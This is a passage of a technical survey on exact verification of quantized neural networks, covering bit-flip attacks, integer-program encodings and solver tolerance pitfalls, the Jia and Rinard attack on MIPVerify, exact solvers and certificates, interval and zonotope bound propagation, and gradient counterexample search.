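This can change the verdict on a device that rounds its layer outputs. For example, at the input (10, 2), one flip turns 5 into 7. With rounding, the first score is (12 · 3 + 7 · 17)/16 = 9.6875, which becomes 10 and ties with the second score, so the class changes to 1. Without rounding, the scores are 9.84 and 10.03 and class 2 still wins, so a verifier that ignores the rounding would classify this flip as harmless.

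Each task in the next table combines one network, one input region (or one safety property, for ACAS Xu) and one limit on the number of flips. The program had one hour per task.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved by bounds | Proved by integer program | Attack found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six small 8-bit networks, one flip, unperturbed images | 120 | 47 | 4 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, 8 bits | 165 | 11 | 3 | 133 | 18 |
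| MNIST, three hidden layers of 100 | 360 | 302 | 14 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, five hidden layers of 100 | 360 | 290 | 6 | 10 | 54 |

The tool decided all 2,160 tasks for the small MNIST networks. Zhang and colleagues write that it verified the absence of attacks in every one, but in 69 of the 120 tasks in the first row, flipping one bit was enough to change the class of an unmodified image. Even so, the bounds proved at least 99.2% of the parameters safe on average in each of these networks. A device maker could then protect only the remaining parameters, which might be vulnerable.

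## Strict inequalities, big-M constants and solver tolerances

Gurobi uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and accepts solutions that violate constraints slightly, so even a mathematically exact encoding can produce a wrong answer. Users can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof provides no input to test. A modelling choice that must risk one of these errors should therefore risk false counterexamples.

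### What Gurobi accepts as a solution

According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default lets a linear constraint fail by up to 10^−6 and counts a variable as an integer if its value is within 10^−5 of an integer. These defaults are from the manual for version 13.0 and may differ in version 14.0, which has since been released. Both tolerances are absolute, so multiplying a constraint by 16 makes the allowed error 16 times smaller in the original units.

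A solver can report a barely infeasible model as either feasible or infeasible. Gurobi's documentation gives the example of x ≤ 0 together with x ≥ 10^−10, which has no exact solution but has one within tolerance. The solver accepts such a solution if it finds one but does not search for them. Its answer can therefore depend on the algorithm, or on whether preprocessing has fixed a variable and so removed its tolerance.

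Large differences between coefficients can cause a verifier to report a false proof. An example in the Gurobi manual starts with a linear program whose optimal value is about −4,497 and randomly rescales its columns, which gives a mathematically equivalent problem. With factors of up to 10^8, the coefficients range from 3 × 10^−13 to 10^15, and Gurobi stops after 488 iterations with the message "Infeasible or unbounded". A verifier that treated this message as infeasibility would wrongly report that the property holds. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude.

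Setting every tolerance to its minimum does not remove the risk. *GUROBI General Feasibility*, from the documentation of AIMMS, a modelling package that calls Gurobi, warns that the solver may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the feasibility tolerance is too low.

### Choosing ε for a strict inequality

QVIP replaces each strict inequality g < 0 with g + ε ≤ 0. In the running example, g is always a multiple of 1/16, so its largest negative value is −0.0625. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow any ε between 0 and 0.0625.

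If ε is too large, the model excludes some inputs. At (3, 1) the first hidden neuron has the value 0.4375 before rounding. With ε = 0.1, an output of 0 would require 0.5375 ≤ 0.5 and an output of 1 would require 0.4375 ≥ 0.5, so the model has no solution for this input. Excluding (3, 1) does not affect the verdict, because the network assigns it to class 2. With ε = 0.4, however, the model also excludes both counterexamples at radius 8, (2, 2) and (2, 0), and the solver would report a false proof.

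An ε that is safe for one network can be too large for another. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, the first computing layer divides by 512 at every bit-width, so ε must be below 0.00195. A value of 0.03, which is safe for the small network, would exclude 15 of every 512 possible remainders at each active neuron. If 32 neurons are active and their remainders are evenly spread and independent, the encoding excludes about 60% of all inputs.

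If ε is smaller than the feasibility tolerance, it may have no effect. For example, with ε = 10^−7 and the input (3, 0), y₂ is exactly 4.5 before rounding. An output of y₂ = 4 should be infeasible, but it violates the constraint by only 10^−7, so the solver can accept it, as if ties rounded to the even integer. Then (3, 0) appears to be a counterexample at radius 7 even though the network rounds half up.

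With whole-number coefficients there is no need to choose ε. Multiplying QVIP's upper inequality for y₁ by 16 gives

```
9x₁ − 20x₂ + 1  ≤  8v₀ + 24v₁ + 40v₂ + … + 1000v₆₂ + 16M·v₆₃
```

Both sides are whole numbers, so the margin is 1, a million times the tolerance. The compact encoding's rounding inequalities already have this form. The integrality tolerance still applies to the inputs. If each of 784 pixels were off by 10^−5 and each weight had magnitude 127, the sum could shift by 0.996, almost the entire margin. Such a solution is very unlikely, because every error would have to shift the sum in the same direction, but the default tolerances allow it.

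Setting ε to 0 lets each tie round either way, so a proof holds for every tie-breaking rule. The solver still proves robustness at radius 5 around (10, 2). At radius 6, the model admits (4, 2), where the scores before rounding are 2.5 and 3.5 and can both round to 3. The real network rounds half up and gets 3 and 4, so this is a false counterexample.

### Real-valued scales

EQV's rounding constraints contain the same kind of constant, in the form a − r ≤ 0.5 − ε. Huang and colleagues point out that the sum inside a is always an integer, so a suitable ε can be found from the factor s_w s_x / s_y by calculating which value of a comes closest to a rounding border from below. For example, if the factor is 1.25/31 = 5/124 and the bias and zero point are integers, every a is a multiple of 1/124. The sum 37 gives 185/124 ≈ 1.492, which is 1/124 below the border at 1.5, so ε must be less than 1/124,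 or about 0.008.

Factors in real networks are often much smaller. Weight, input and output scales of 0.005, 1/255 and 0.05 give a factor of about 0.0004, and the outputs from 0 to 255 cover about 640,000 different sums. If these sums are evenly spread between the borders, the closest lies about 1.6 × 10^−6 below a border. Over a layer of 100 such neurons, the smallest gap is around 10^−8. An ε below that gap is too small for Gurobi to enforce within its tolerance, while an ε above the tolerance excludes some real inputs.

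The smaller ε is the better choice, because it tends to produce false counterexamples rather than miss real ones. With ε = 10^−5, each active neuron excludes about one input in 100,000, which matters if the only counterexample in the region is among them. A user can avoid choosing ε by stating the borders as integers. With the factor 5/124 and no zero point or bias, the output is 4 exactly when the sum lies between 87 and 111, and QVIP's staircase constraints can use these integers directly. This again requires one Boolean per output value, but only for neurons whose gap is too small for the solver to resolve.

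### Big-M leakage

In the compact encoding, the constraint m ≤ M·p forces m to be 0 when the binary variable p is 0. But the solver accepts p = 0.00001 as 0. With M = 1,000,000, the constraint becomes m ≤ 10. At the input (2, 2), where r = −1 and the first hidden neuron should output 0, the model also allows outputs of 1 to 10.

The misclassification constraints can admit false solutions in the same way. In a ten-class network, a solver may set one rival's variable to 0.99999 and another's to 0.00001. These add up to exactly 1, as the encoding requires, but the first rival's constraint holds even if its score is up to 10 below the original class's. Nearly every input near a decision boundary could then pass for a counterexample.

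Leakage only adds solutions, so by itself it produces false counterexamples. An M that is too small removes solutions and can produce a false proof, which is why published encodings specify "extremely large" constants. However, large constants also widen the range of the coefficients, which already spans almost nine orders of magnitude when M = 1,000,000 and terms are divided by 512.

The best constants are the smallest valid ones, and they follow from each neuron's range. Suppose that r lies between L and U. In m ≤ r + M(1 − p), the case p = 0 sets m to 0, so M must be at least −L. In m ≤ M·p, the case p = 1 sets m to r, so M must be at least U. The same reasoning for the upper limit gives these values for the running example:

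| Constraint | M must be at least | All inputs from 0 to 63 | Radius 4 around (10, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁: m ≤ r + M(1 − p) | −L | 79 | 4 |
| y₁: m ≤ M·p | U | 35 | 8 |
| y₂: y₂ ≥ m − M·q | U − 63 | 98 | not needed |
| y₂: y₂ ≥ 63 − M(1 − q) | 63 − smallest m | 63 | not needed |

The output neurons never reach their upper limit, so they need no big-M constants. For a property over signed 8-bit scores, M = 256 is always enough. With an integrality tolerance of 0.00001, this M can loosen a constraint by 256 × 0.00001, or about 0.003, which cannot change the result of comparing two integers. The ranges used to set M come from bound propagation, which should use integer arithmetic because rounding could make a bound slightly too tight and M too small.

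The largest safe M depends on the encoding. In m ≤ M·p, m is an integer, so the leak matters only when it approaches 1, at an M of about 100,000. For an 8-bit neuron with 784 inputs, an M of 50,000 is large enough for any weights and leaks by at most 0.5. In QVIP's inequalities, the leak is compared with the weighted sum itself, which moves in steps of 1/512 in the trained networks, so an M of more than a few hundred can leak by more than one step.

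Where the ranges stay wide, the user can tighten the integrality tolerance, *IntFeasTol* in Gurobi, to as little as 10^−9. Gurobi warns that very tight values may significantly increase the running time. It also says that tightening helps only to a limited extent and that IntegralityFocus is a better remedy. Indicator constraints, which need no M, may give more accurate solutions but often require more processing.

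### A verifier that was wrong

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate published robustness guarantees. They attacked MIPVerify, which translates a real-valued network into a MILP and solves it with Gurobi. The networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified MNIST digits or CIFAR10 images.

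The attack starts from an image that the verifier declares robust and darkens it until the verifier is about to change its answer. The verifier then returns the image in the surrounding region that is closest to being misclassified. The attack tries random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 per pixel to push that image across the decision boundary that the actual software computes. Jia and Rinard tested this on 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of the same convolution, on a CPU and a GPU. In 82 of the 320 cases, the attack found a misclassified image inside the region that the verifier had declared safe.

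Jia and Rinard deliberately placed the images at the boundary, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false. They found that looser methods withstood the attack better. CROWN, a bound propagation method, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify claimed to prove every image in both sets robust. A small remaining margin is a warning sign, although Jia and Rinard caution that requiring a margin does not guarantee that a proof is correct.

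They suggest quantized networks as a solution. This addresses the errors from the network, since a network that computes with integers gives the same result on every correct implementation. But the errors in their experiment also came from the verifier, and Gurobi still uses floating-point arithmetic to solve integer programs. Verification of a quantized network is fully exact only if the solver is exact too.

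### Exact solvers and checkable proofs

An exact solver stores numbers as fractions and uses no tolerances. The open-source solver SCIP has had an exact mode for MILPs since version 10.0. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the user turns it on by setting the parameter `exact/enabled` to true before loading the problem. SCIP still uses floating-point heuristics to find solutions, but corrects their results exactly. In this mode a binary variable is exactly 0 or 1, so a big-M constant cannot multiply a small integrality error and loosen a constraint. Large constants still loosen the relaxation.

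SCIP also writes a certificate in a format called VIPR, which records the reasoning behind its bounds so that a separate program can check it. The certificate for radius 5 around (10, 2), where the relaxation alone proves robustness, could consist of seven multipliers:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| z₂ − z₁ ≤ 0 | 256 |
| 16z₁ − 12y₁ − 5y₂ ≤ 8 | 16 |
| 13y₁ + 7y₂ − 16z₂ ≤ 7 | 16 |
| 9x₁ − 20x₂ − 16y₁ ≤ 7 | 1 |
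| 24x₁ + 17x₂ − 16y₂ ≤ 7 | 2 |
| −x₁ ≤ −5 | 57 |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | 14 |

Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −24, which is impossible. The check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers. A proof with branching needs a list of multipliers for every branch the solver closes.

Approximate multipliers can still give a rigorous proof if every variable has a finite range. If a floating-point solver returned 1.001 instead of 1 for the fourth constraint, the sum would be 0.009x₁ − 0.02x₂ − 0.016y₁ ≤ −23.993. The left-hand side is never below −1.2 within the variables' bounds, so the inequality still cannot hold. A conservative solver similarly rounds every calculation in the safe direction.

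A certificate covers only the model it was written for. If ε is too large or M too small, a valid certificate proves the infeasibility of constraints that don't match the network. *RPX* (2026) addresses part of this gap with certificates for the relation between two MILPs, including ones with different variables. Such a certificate could, for example, show that the compact encoding and QVIP's encoding describe the same neuron, but not that either one matches the network.

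Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that nobody had applied exact or conservative MILP solvers to neural network verification. It is unclear whether anyone has since used one on a quantized network. Quantized networks are the natural place to start because they largely avoid two of the three obstacles that Jia and Rinard list. Their weights and scales are exact fractions, so the verifier can build the model without rounding, and integer hardware can run the network exactly as modelled. The third obstacle is the solvers' speed, which Jia and Rinard expected to be unsatisfactory.

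### Checking an answer

A user who relies on a floating-point solver can still catch most errors with a few checks:

1. Replay every counterexample. Round the input variables to integers, confirm that they lie in the region, and run the network in integer arithmetic. If the class doesn't change, compare the hidden values with the solver's. The first neuron that differs shows which constraint leaked. Then tighten that constraint and solve again. A failed replay leaves the property undecided.
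2. Solve every proof again with a feasibility tolerance of 10^−9. Gurobi recommends this for models at the edge of infeasibility. If the answers differ, treat the property as undecided.
3. Solve important proofs with a second solver, preferably an exact one. IBM's CPLEX accepts an integrality tolerance of 0, but IBM's *integrality tolerance* notes that round-off may still leave small deviations. Using a second solver does not detect a wrong ε or M, since both solvers receive the same model.
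4. Weaken the property and solve again. In the running example, replace z₁ ≥ z₂ with z₁ ≥ z₂ − 1. At radius 1 the model remains infeasible, so the proof has a margin of a whole score. At radius 4 the solver finds (6, 0), with the scores (5, 6), so that proof has no such margin and deserves the other checks.
5. Enumerate small boxes and compare the results with the solver's. This tests the whole chain, including the constants.

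Enumerating the small network's 4,096 inputs is quick and shows that only nine belong to class 1: (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), (0, 5), (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 0) and (2, 2). For any other input, the maximum robustness radius is one less than the L∞ distance to the nearest of these nine, which gives 4,087 test cases for a new implementation.

For an image network, letting four pixels vary by up to 4 in either direction and fixing the rest leaves at most 6,561 inputs to run. Boxes near a decision boundary make the best tests, because tolerances are most likely to change the answer there. One can find such boxes by starting from a known counterexample, keeping most of its pixels, and varying the few that separate it from a correctly classified image.

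## Using bound propagation to shrink or replace the integer program

Bound propagation works layer by layer, computing a range for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can take in the input region. It takes little more time than running the network. The ranges provide small constants to replace a generic M, and they show which parts of the encoding the solver doesn't need. Sometimes the ranges alone prove the property, without an integer program.

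### Interval analysis

The simplest method, interval analysis, keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron. The smallest possible weighted sum uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. The largest sum uses the opposite bounds. Rounding and clipping never decrease when their input increases, so applying them to the smallest and largest sums gives the bounds on the neuron's output.

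At radius 4 around (10, 2), x₁ runs from 6 to 14 and x₂ from 0 to 6:

```
        lower end                                  upper end
y₁:     (9·6 − 20·6)/16  = −4.125  → 0             (9·14 − 20·0)/16  =  7.875  → 8
y₂:     (24·6 + 17·0)/16 =  9      → 9             (24·14 + 17·6)/16 = 27.375  → 27
z₁:     (12·0 + 5·9)/16  =  2.8125 → 3             (12·8 + 5·27)/16  = 14.4375 → 14
z₂:     (13·0 + 7·9)/16  =  3.9375 → 4             (13·8 + 7·27)/16  = 18.3125 → 18
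```

The ranges of the hidden neurons are exact, because some input in the box reaches each end. The output ranges are too wide; the true ranges are 4 to 13 for z₁ and 5 to 16 for z₂. The lower bound of 3 for z₁ comes from combining y₁ = 0 with y₂ = 9, but only the input (6, 0) gives y₂ = 9, and there y₁ = 3. Interval propagation treats the hidden neurons as independent even though both depend on the same two inputs, and the resulting bounds get looser with every layer.

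QVIP's encoding needs one Boolean for each value still in range, which makes 9 + 19 + 12 + 15 = 55 Booleans instead of 256. The count is 24 at radius 1 and 81 at radius 7.

The inequality encoding shrinks even further. At radius 4, y₂, z₁ and z₂ never reach either clipping limit, so two rounding inequalities describe each of them. The first hidden neuron never reaches 63 but can fall below 0, so its lower clip needs a binary variable, the only one in the model. Up to radius 2, this neuron's sum never rounds to a negative number, so the model needs no binary variables, although its other variables must still be integers.

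### From ranges to a proof

Class 1 wins ties, so the ranges prove that class 2 wins only if the lowest z₂ is above the highest z₁. Even at radius 1, the computed ranges overlap, with z₁ between 5 and 10 and z₂ between 7 and 13. Tighter ranges would not help, because the exact ones, 6 to 9 for z₁ and 8 to 12 for z₂, also overlap. They overlap even though class 2 wins at all nine inputs, because the lowest z₂ and the highest z₁ occur at different inputs.

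A verifier can avoid this by bounding the difference between the two scores instead of each score separately. The rounding inequalities of the output layer imply that class 1 can win only if y₁ + 2y₂ is at most 15, so a lower bound above 15 on this sum proves robustness. At radius 4, the intervals give a lower bound of 0 + 2 · 9 = 18, so the network is robust.

| Radius | Ranges of z₁ and z₂ | y₁ + 2y₂ at least, by intervals | At least, by LP relaxation | Smallest actual value |
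|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–10 and 7–13 | 31 | 31.6 | 34 |
| 4 | 3–14 and 4–18 | 18 | 20.1 | 21 |
| 5 | 3–15 and 4–20 | 16 | 16.5 | 19 |
| 6 | 2–17 and 3–22 | 12 | 12.9 | 14 |
| 7 | 2–18 and 2–23 | 10 | 9.4 | 12 |

(The LP column is for the inequality encoding without the ranges from interval analysis.)

Both methods prove robustness at every radius up to 5, so for this network a few multiplications are enough to match the linear program, provided that the verifier bounds the difference between the scores. For a ten-class network, the verifier must bound nine such differences.

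At radius 7 the intervals give a better bound than the linear program. Interval analysis rounds the smallest value of y₂ up from 4.5 to 5, while the linear program allows values as low as 4.0625. Adding the intervals to the linear program as variable bounds raises its result to about 10.1, better than either method alone.

Even the tightest bound on y₁ + 2y₂ cannot prove robustness at radius 6, because the sum can fall to 14 there. The network is still robust at radii 6 and 7, but proving this also requires knowing that the scores are integers.

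### Cuts and branching at radii 6 and 7

A cut is an extra inequality that every integer solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. Since y₁ is at least 0, the condition y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 15 implies that y₂ ≤ 7.5. But y₂ is an integer, so y₂ ≤ 7. Inserting this into the rounding inequality for y₂ gives a condition on the inputs:

```
24x₁ + 17x₂ − 7  ≤  16y₂  ≤  112,     so     24x₁ + 17x₂  ≤  119
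```

At radius 6, x₁ is at least 4, which leaves two of the 117 inputs in the box, (4, 0) and (4, 1). Both score (3, 4). At radius 7, the cut leaves five of 150 inputs: (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 1). The network assigns all five to class 2, so it is robust at that radius.

Alternatively, the verifier can split the input box and run interval analysis on each part. Four parts prove radius 6:

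| Part of the box | Why class 2 wins |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 5 | y₂ ≥ 8, so y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 16 |
| x₁ = 4, x₂ ≥ 2 | y₂ ≥ 8, so y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 16 |
| (4, 0) | scores (3, 4) |
| (4, 1) | scores (3, 4) |

Splitting the inputs into eight parts is enough for radius 7. With integer inputs, splitting always ends, because a part with a single input has exact bounds. Intervals can therefore support a complete verifier. Lechner and colleagues (2023) developed one in *Quantization-aware interval bound propagation for training certifiably robust quantized neural networks*, using intervals that follow the network's integer arithmetic. They also train the network with these intervals, so that its robustness can be proved with intervals afterward.

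Training matters here because splitting alone scales badly. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once produces 2^784 parts, so the method works on images only if the interval bounds prove the property on most of the region with few splits.

### Linear bounds for rounding and clipping

Many verifiers for real-valued networks bound each neuron by linear functions instead of constants, which keeps some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. These verifiers have rules for the ReLU, but usually none for rounding. Huang and colleagues added rules for rounding and clipping to Marabou, an open-source verifier, and use its bounds in EQV. In slightly simplified notation, they are

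```
rounding:   a − 0.5 + ε  ≤  r  ≤  a + 0.5
clipping:   m = lb + ReLU(r − lb)          y = ub − ReLU(ub − m)
```

The first line is the pair of rounding inequalities from EQV's integer program, used here to propagate bounds forward. The second line replaces the clip with two ReLUs, so Marabou's existing rules apply. With limits 0 and 63, a rounded value of 111 gives m = 111 and y = 63 − ReLU(−48) = 63. A rounded value of −4 gives m = 0 and y = 63 − 63 = 0.

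For the first hidden neuron at radius 4, the offset rule puts r between about −4.56 and 8.375. Because r is an integer, the verifier can tighten this range to between −4 and 8. The second ReLU is always active at this radius, so the error comes only from the offset and the first ReLU, as in the relaxation of the inequality encoding.

Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clipping as a single operation instead. They describe the possible values of a layer by a zonotope, in which each value is a constant plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. The inputs at radius 4 are x₁ = 10 + 4ε₁ and x₂ = 3 + 3ε₂, and the hidden neurons before rounding are

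```
a₁  =   1.875  + 2.25ε₁ − 3.75ε₂
a₂  =  18.1875 + 6ε₁    + 3.1875ε₂
```

Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact. For the round-and-clip staircase, Debbas and colleagues use a strip between two parallel lines and give its slope λ for six cases. Let a lie between l and u, let C be the upper limit (the lower limit is 0), and let r_l and r_u be the rounded ends, with r_u at most C:

| Case | What happens on the range | Strip |
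|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything clips to 0 | y = 0 |
| 2 | everything clips to C | y = C |
| 3 | no clipping | a − 0.5 to a + 0.5, or a constant if there is only one step |
| 4 | clipping at both ends | λ is the smaller of C/(u − 0.5) and C/(C − l − 0.5) |
| 5 | clipping only at 0 | λ = r_u/(r_u − l − 0.5) |
| 6 | clipping only at C | λ = (C − r_l)/(u − r_l − 0.5) |

The first hidden neuron is in case 5, with λ = 8/11.625 ≈ 0.688, and the strip is

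```
0.688a₁ − 0.344  ≤  y₁  ≤  0.688a₁ + 2.839
```

The strip's vertical width is 3.18. Relaxing rounding and clipping one after the other gives a width of 3.33, even with the inward-rounded ends −4 and 8, and adds two new symbols instead of one. Debbas and colleagues prove that no strip with parallel edges is narrower. They consider both sides of each jump, so within a range the strip is valid for either tie-breaking rule. But if an end of the range is a tie, r_l or r_u has to follow the device's rule.

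Using this strip for y₁ and case 3 for y₂ gives

```
y₁ + 2y₂  =  38.91 + 13.55ε₁ + 3.79ε₂ + 1.59ε₃ + ε₄  ≥  18.98
```

The coefficient of ε₂ is small because y₁ falls and y₂ rises as x₂ increases, so their effects partly cancel. Intervals can't represent this cancellation and give a lower bound of only 18. But a plain zonotope also allows y₁ to be as low as −3.18, and at larger radii this looseness outweighs the gain from tracking the cancellation. At radius 5 the zonotope gives a lower bound of 15.4, still just enough for a proof, while intervals give 16. At radius 7 the zonotope gives 8.6 and intervals give 10.

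The second version of the method, constrained zonotopes, removes impossible values with extra inequalities such as y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≤ 8, then solves linear programs to get the final bounds. This version is claimed to describe the convex hull of the staircase exactly with up to four inequalities per neuron. Debbas and colleagues use two per neuron in their main experiments, because the full set narrowed the final bounds by less than 0.6% and was slower.

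### Where the zonotopes lose

Debbas and colleagues use their zonotopes to bound quantization error rather than to prove robustness. They compared the zonotopes with QEBVerif's symbolic mode, without its integer program, on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the output error bounds, so smaller is better.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
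|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

Constrained zonotopes give clearly tighter bounds than QEBVerif at radii 3 and 6, but looser bounds from radius 13 on. The gain at small radii comes mostly from the coarser formats. At radius 6 with 6-bit numbers, the width is 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for QEBVerif, but with 10-bit numbers QEBVerif is slightly tighter, at 2.8 against 3.7. Plain zonotopes take 1 to 3 milliseconds at every radius.

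At radius 19, both zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. Real quantization error should fall sharply with four more bits, so nearly all of the width must come from the relaxations. The method computes one zonotope for the real-valued network and one for the quantized network, then subtracts them. Each zonotope has separate symbols for its relaxation errors, so these errors can't cancel in the subtraction. QEBVerif tracks the difference between the networks directly, which probably explains its advantage at large radii.

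Giving the two networks the same input symbols did not help on average (361.18 against 361.11 for plain zonotopes), which suggests that the hidden layers cause most of the loss of precision. All the experiments use a single reference input, so the radius at which QEBVerif overtakes the zonotopes may be different for other inputs.

### Searching for counterexamples by gradient

Bounds cannot settle a property that is false, and an integer program can take a long time to find a counterexample. EQV therefore also runs its gradient search on a floating-point copy of the network. The search moves the input step by step within the region, in the direction that favours another class.

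Rounding blocks this search because its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jumps, where it has none. Huang and colleagues replace each rounding operation in the copy with

```
y  =  round(x) + x − detach(x)
```

In PyTorch, `detach` returns the same value but makes the gradient calculation treat it as a constant. The last two terms cancel when the network computes its output, so y is the rounded value. In the gradient calculation, only the middle term has a derivative, which is 1, so the gradient passes through as if y were x. Leaving out the rounding would be simpler, but later layers would then compute their gradients at values the quantized network never produces, and the errors would accumulate.

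In the running example, the rewritten gradient of z₂ − z₁ is 57/256 for x₁ and 14/256 for x₂ as long as y₁ is not clipped, so lowering both inputs favors class 1. Starting from (10, 2) and moving each input by 1 per step, the search passes through (9, 1) and (8, 0) and after eight steps reaches (2, 0), which is one of the two counterexamples at radius 8. At radius 7 the search stops at (3, 0), which is a counterexample only if the copy rounds ties to the even integer.

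### What bounds and search add to EQV's integer program

Huang and colleagues tested three versions of EQV on 100 images with a limit of 300 seconds per image, as in their comparison with QVIP. Each cell of the table lists the number of timeouts for the plain integer program, the program with bounds, and the program with bounds and gradient search, in that order.

| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
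|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 2 | 31 / 36 / 17 | 57 / 60 / 15 |
| 2 of 100 | 7 / 3 / 3 | 77 / 38 / 32 | 98 / 81 / 73 | 98 / 94 / 73 |
| 3 of 100 | 95 / 8 / 5 | 100 / 78 / 72 | 99 / 96 / 78 | 99 / 99 / 54 |
| 2 of 256 | 67 / 11 / 10 | 99 / 62 / 55 | 99 / 99 / 77 | 99 / 99 / 50 |
| 2 of 512 | 97 / 16 / 15 | 100 / 89 / 87 | 100 / 99 / 92 | 100 / 100 / 78 |
| convolutional, 4 channels | 94 / 0 / 0 | 84 / 5 / 4 | 70 / 11 / 11 | 46 / 11 / 10 |
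| convolutional, 2 channels | 93 / 2 / 1 | 90 / 9 / 3 | 90 / 38 / 24 | 93 / 55 / 21 |

At radius 4, bounds account for most of the improvement. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they reduce the timeouts from 67 to 11. For the larger convolutional network, they cut the total time from 28,235 to 222 seconds, and the true speedup is larger because 94 of the plain runs hit the time limit. The gain is probably this large because each convolutional neuron takes input from only 16 pixels, which keeps its range narrow.

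At radii 12 and 16, bounds no longer help on the wider fully connected networks, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the gradient search. This search can only find counterexamples, so the improvement mainly reflects how quickly EQV finds them. In longer runs of 30 minutes per image, EQV proved the network with two layers of 256 units robust on 90% of the images at radius 4, 41% at radius 8, 6% at radius 12 and 1% at radius 16. At radius 16, it found counterexamples for 50% of the images and left 49% undecided.

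Adding bounds sometimes makes verification slower. For the smallest network at radius 12, bounds increased the total time from 10,640 to 13,467 seconds and the timeouts from 31 to 36. Huang and colleagues attribute such cases to overhead, but computing the bounds can hardly be the whole cause. At radius 4 on the same network, computing the bounds and solving together took under one second per image, whereas the slowdown at radius 12 averages 28 seconds per image. Unless computing the bounds takes far longer at larger radii, the solver itself must have become slower. Solving time often changes unpredictably after small changes to a model, and with wide ranges the bounds may have changed the search without shortening it.

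Running the integer program and the bound computation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%, much less than the bounds did. The ablation does not test the integer program combined with gradient search alone. That version might do as well as the full tool for radii 12 and 16 on the wider networks.

### Branch and bound without an integer program

The strongest verifiers for real-valued networks rely mainly on linear bound propagation on a GPU, combined with their own branch and bound, rather than on an integer program. They split either the input region or the range of a single neuron and compute new bounds for each part. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition VNN-COMP, works this way.

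Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, added a step to α,β-CROWN that resembles the cut above. Bound propagation produces a linear inequality that every remaining counterexample must satisfy, and the verifier uses it to shrink the box before it splits again. In the running example, that inequality is 57x₁ + 14x₂ ≤ 261. At radius 7 it gives

```
x₁  ≤  (261 − 14·0)/57  =  4.58          x₂  ≤  (261 − 57·3)/14  =  6.43
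```

Because the inputs are integers, these can be rounded down, which leaves 14 of the 150 inputs without any splitting. On ACAS Xu properties, this method with an improved order of steps reduced the number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 2.6 million. A more precise version that uses the inequalities to tighten neuron bounds directly reduced it to 1.5 million. Zhou and colleagues also compared their GPU procedure with Gurobi limited to ten iterations per linear program. A round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

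These results are for real-valued networks. No branch-and-bound verifier from 2025 or 2026 appears to have dedicated rules for splitting on rounding steps. The closest general method is in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) and is also part of α,β-CROWN. It splits neurons with smooth activations, such as the sigmoid and GeLU, and handles multiplications between neurons. It chooses good split points in advance and stores them in a table. According to MathWorks, whose MATLAB software can call α,β-CROWN, the tool's β-CROWN algorithm is complete only if all activations are piecewise linear, such as the ReLU, and the network has no other non-linearity.

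The splitting would carry over to rounding without much trouble. Zhou and colleagues allow a split at any value s, with z ≤ s in one part and z ≥ s in the other. For a rounded neuron, s would be one of the borders between steps, and once a part contains a single step, the output is constant and the bounds are exact. But y₁ has nine steps at radius 4 and would need up to eight splits, whereas a ReLU needs one. A split at 4.5 would also put the tie 4.5 in both parts. Since all values in the small network are multiples of 1/16, moving the split to 4.5 − 1/32 assigns the tie to the upper step, as rounding half up requires.

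A user can already give a quantized network to a ReLU verifier using EQV's two rules, with each rounding error as a free input between −0.5 and 0.5. Every proof is then valid for the quantized network (up to floating-point error in the verifier), but the search is complete only for the relaxed network. At (4, 0), the verifier may lower y₁ from 2.25 to 1.75 and y₂ from 6 to 5.5. The scores before rounding become 3.03 and 3.83, and two more free errors change them to 3.53 and 3.33. Class 1 then scores higher, although the real scores are 3 and 4. Splitting ReLUs doesn't remove this false counterexample, so the verifier proves radius 5 but cannot prove radius 6, however long it runs.

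## Speed and scale compared with bit-vector SMT solving

Bit-vector SMT solving is an exact method that predates the ILP encodings. Like them, it reproduces every rounding step, but it writes the network as a program over fixed-width machine integers and uses a solver to check whether any input makes the program misclassify.

### A neuron as machine arithmetic

For the first hidden neuron of the running example, the bit-vector formula is

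```
s   =  9·x₁ − 20·x₂ + 8                      (signed integer of 14 bits)
t   =  s >> 4                                (shift right by four bits, keeping the sign)
y₁  =  if t < 0 then 0, else if t > 63 then 63, else t
```

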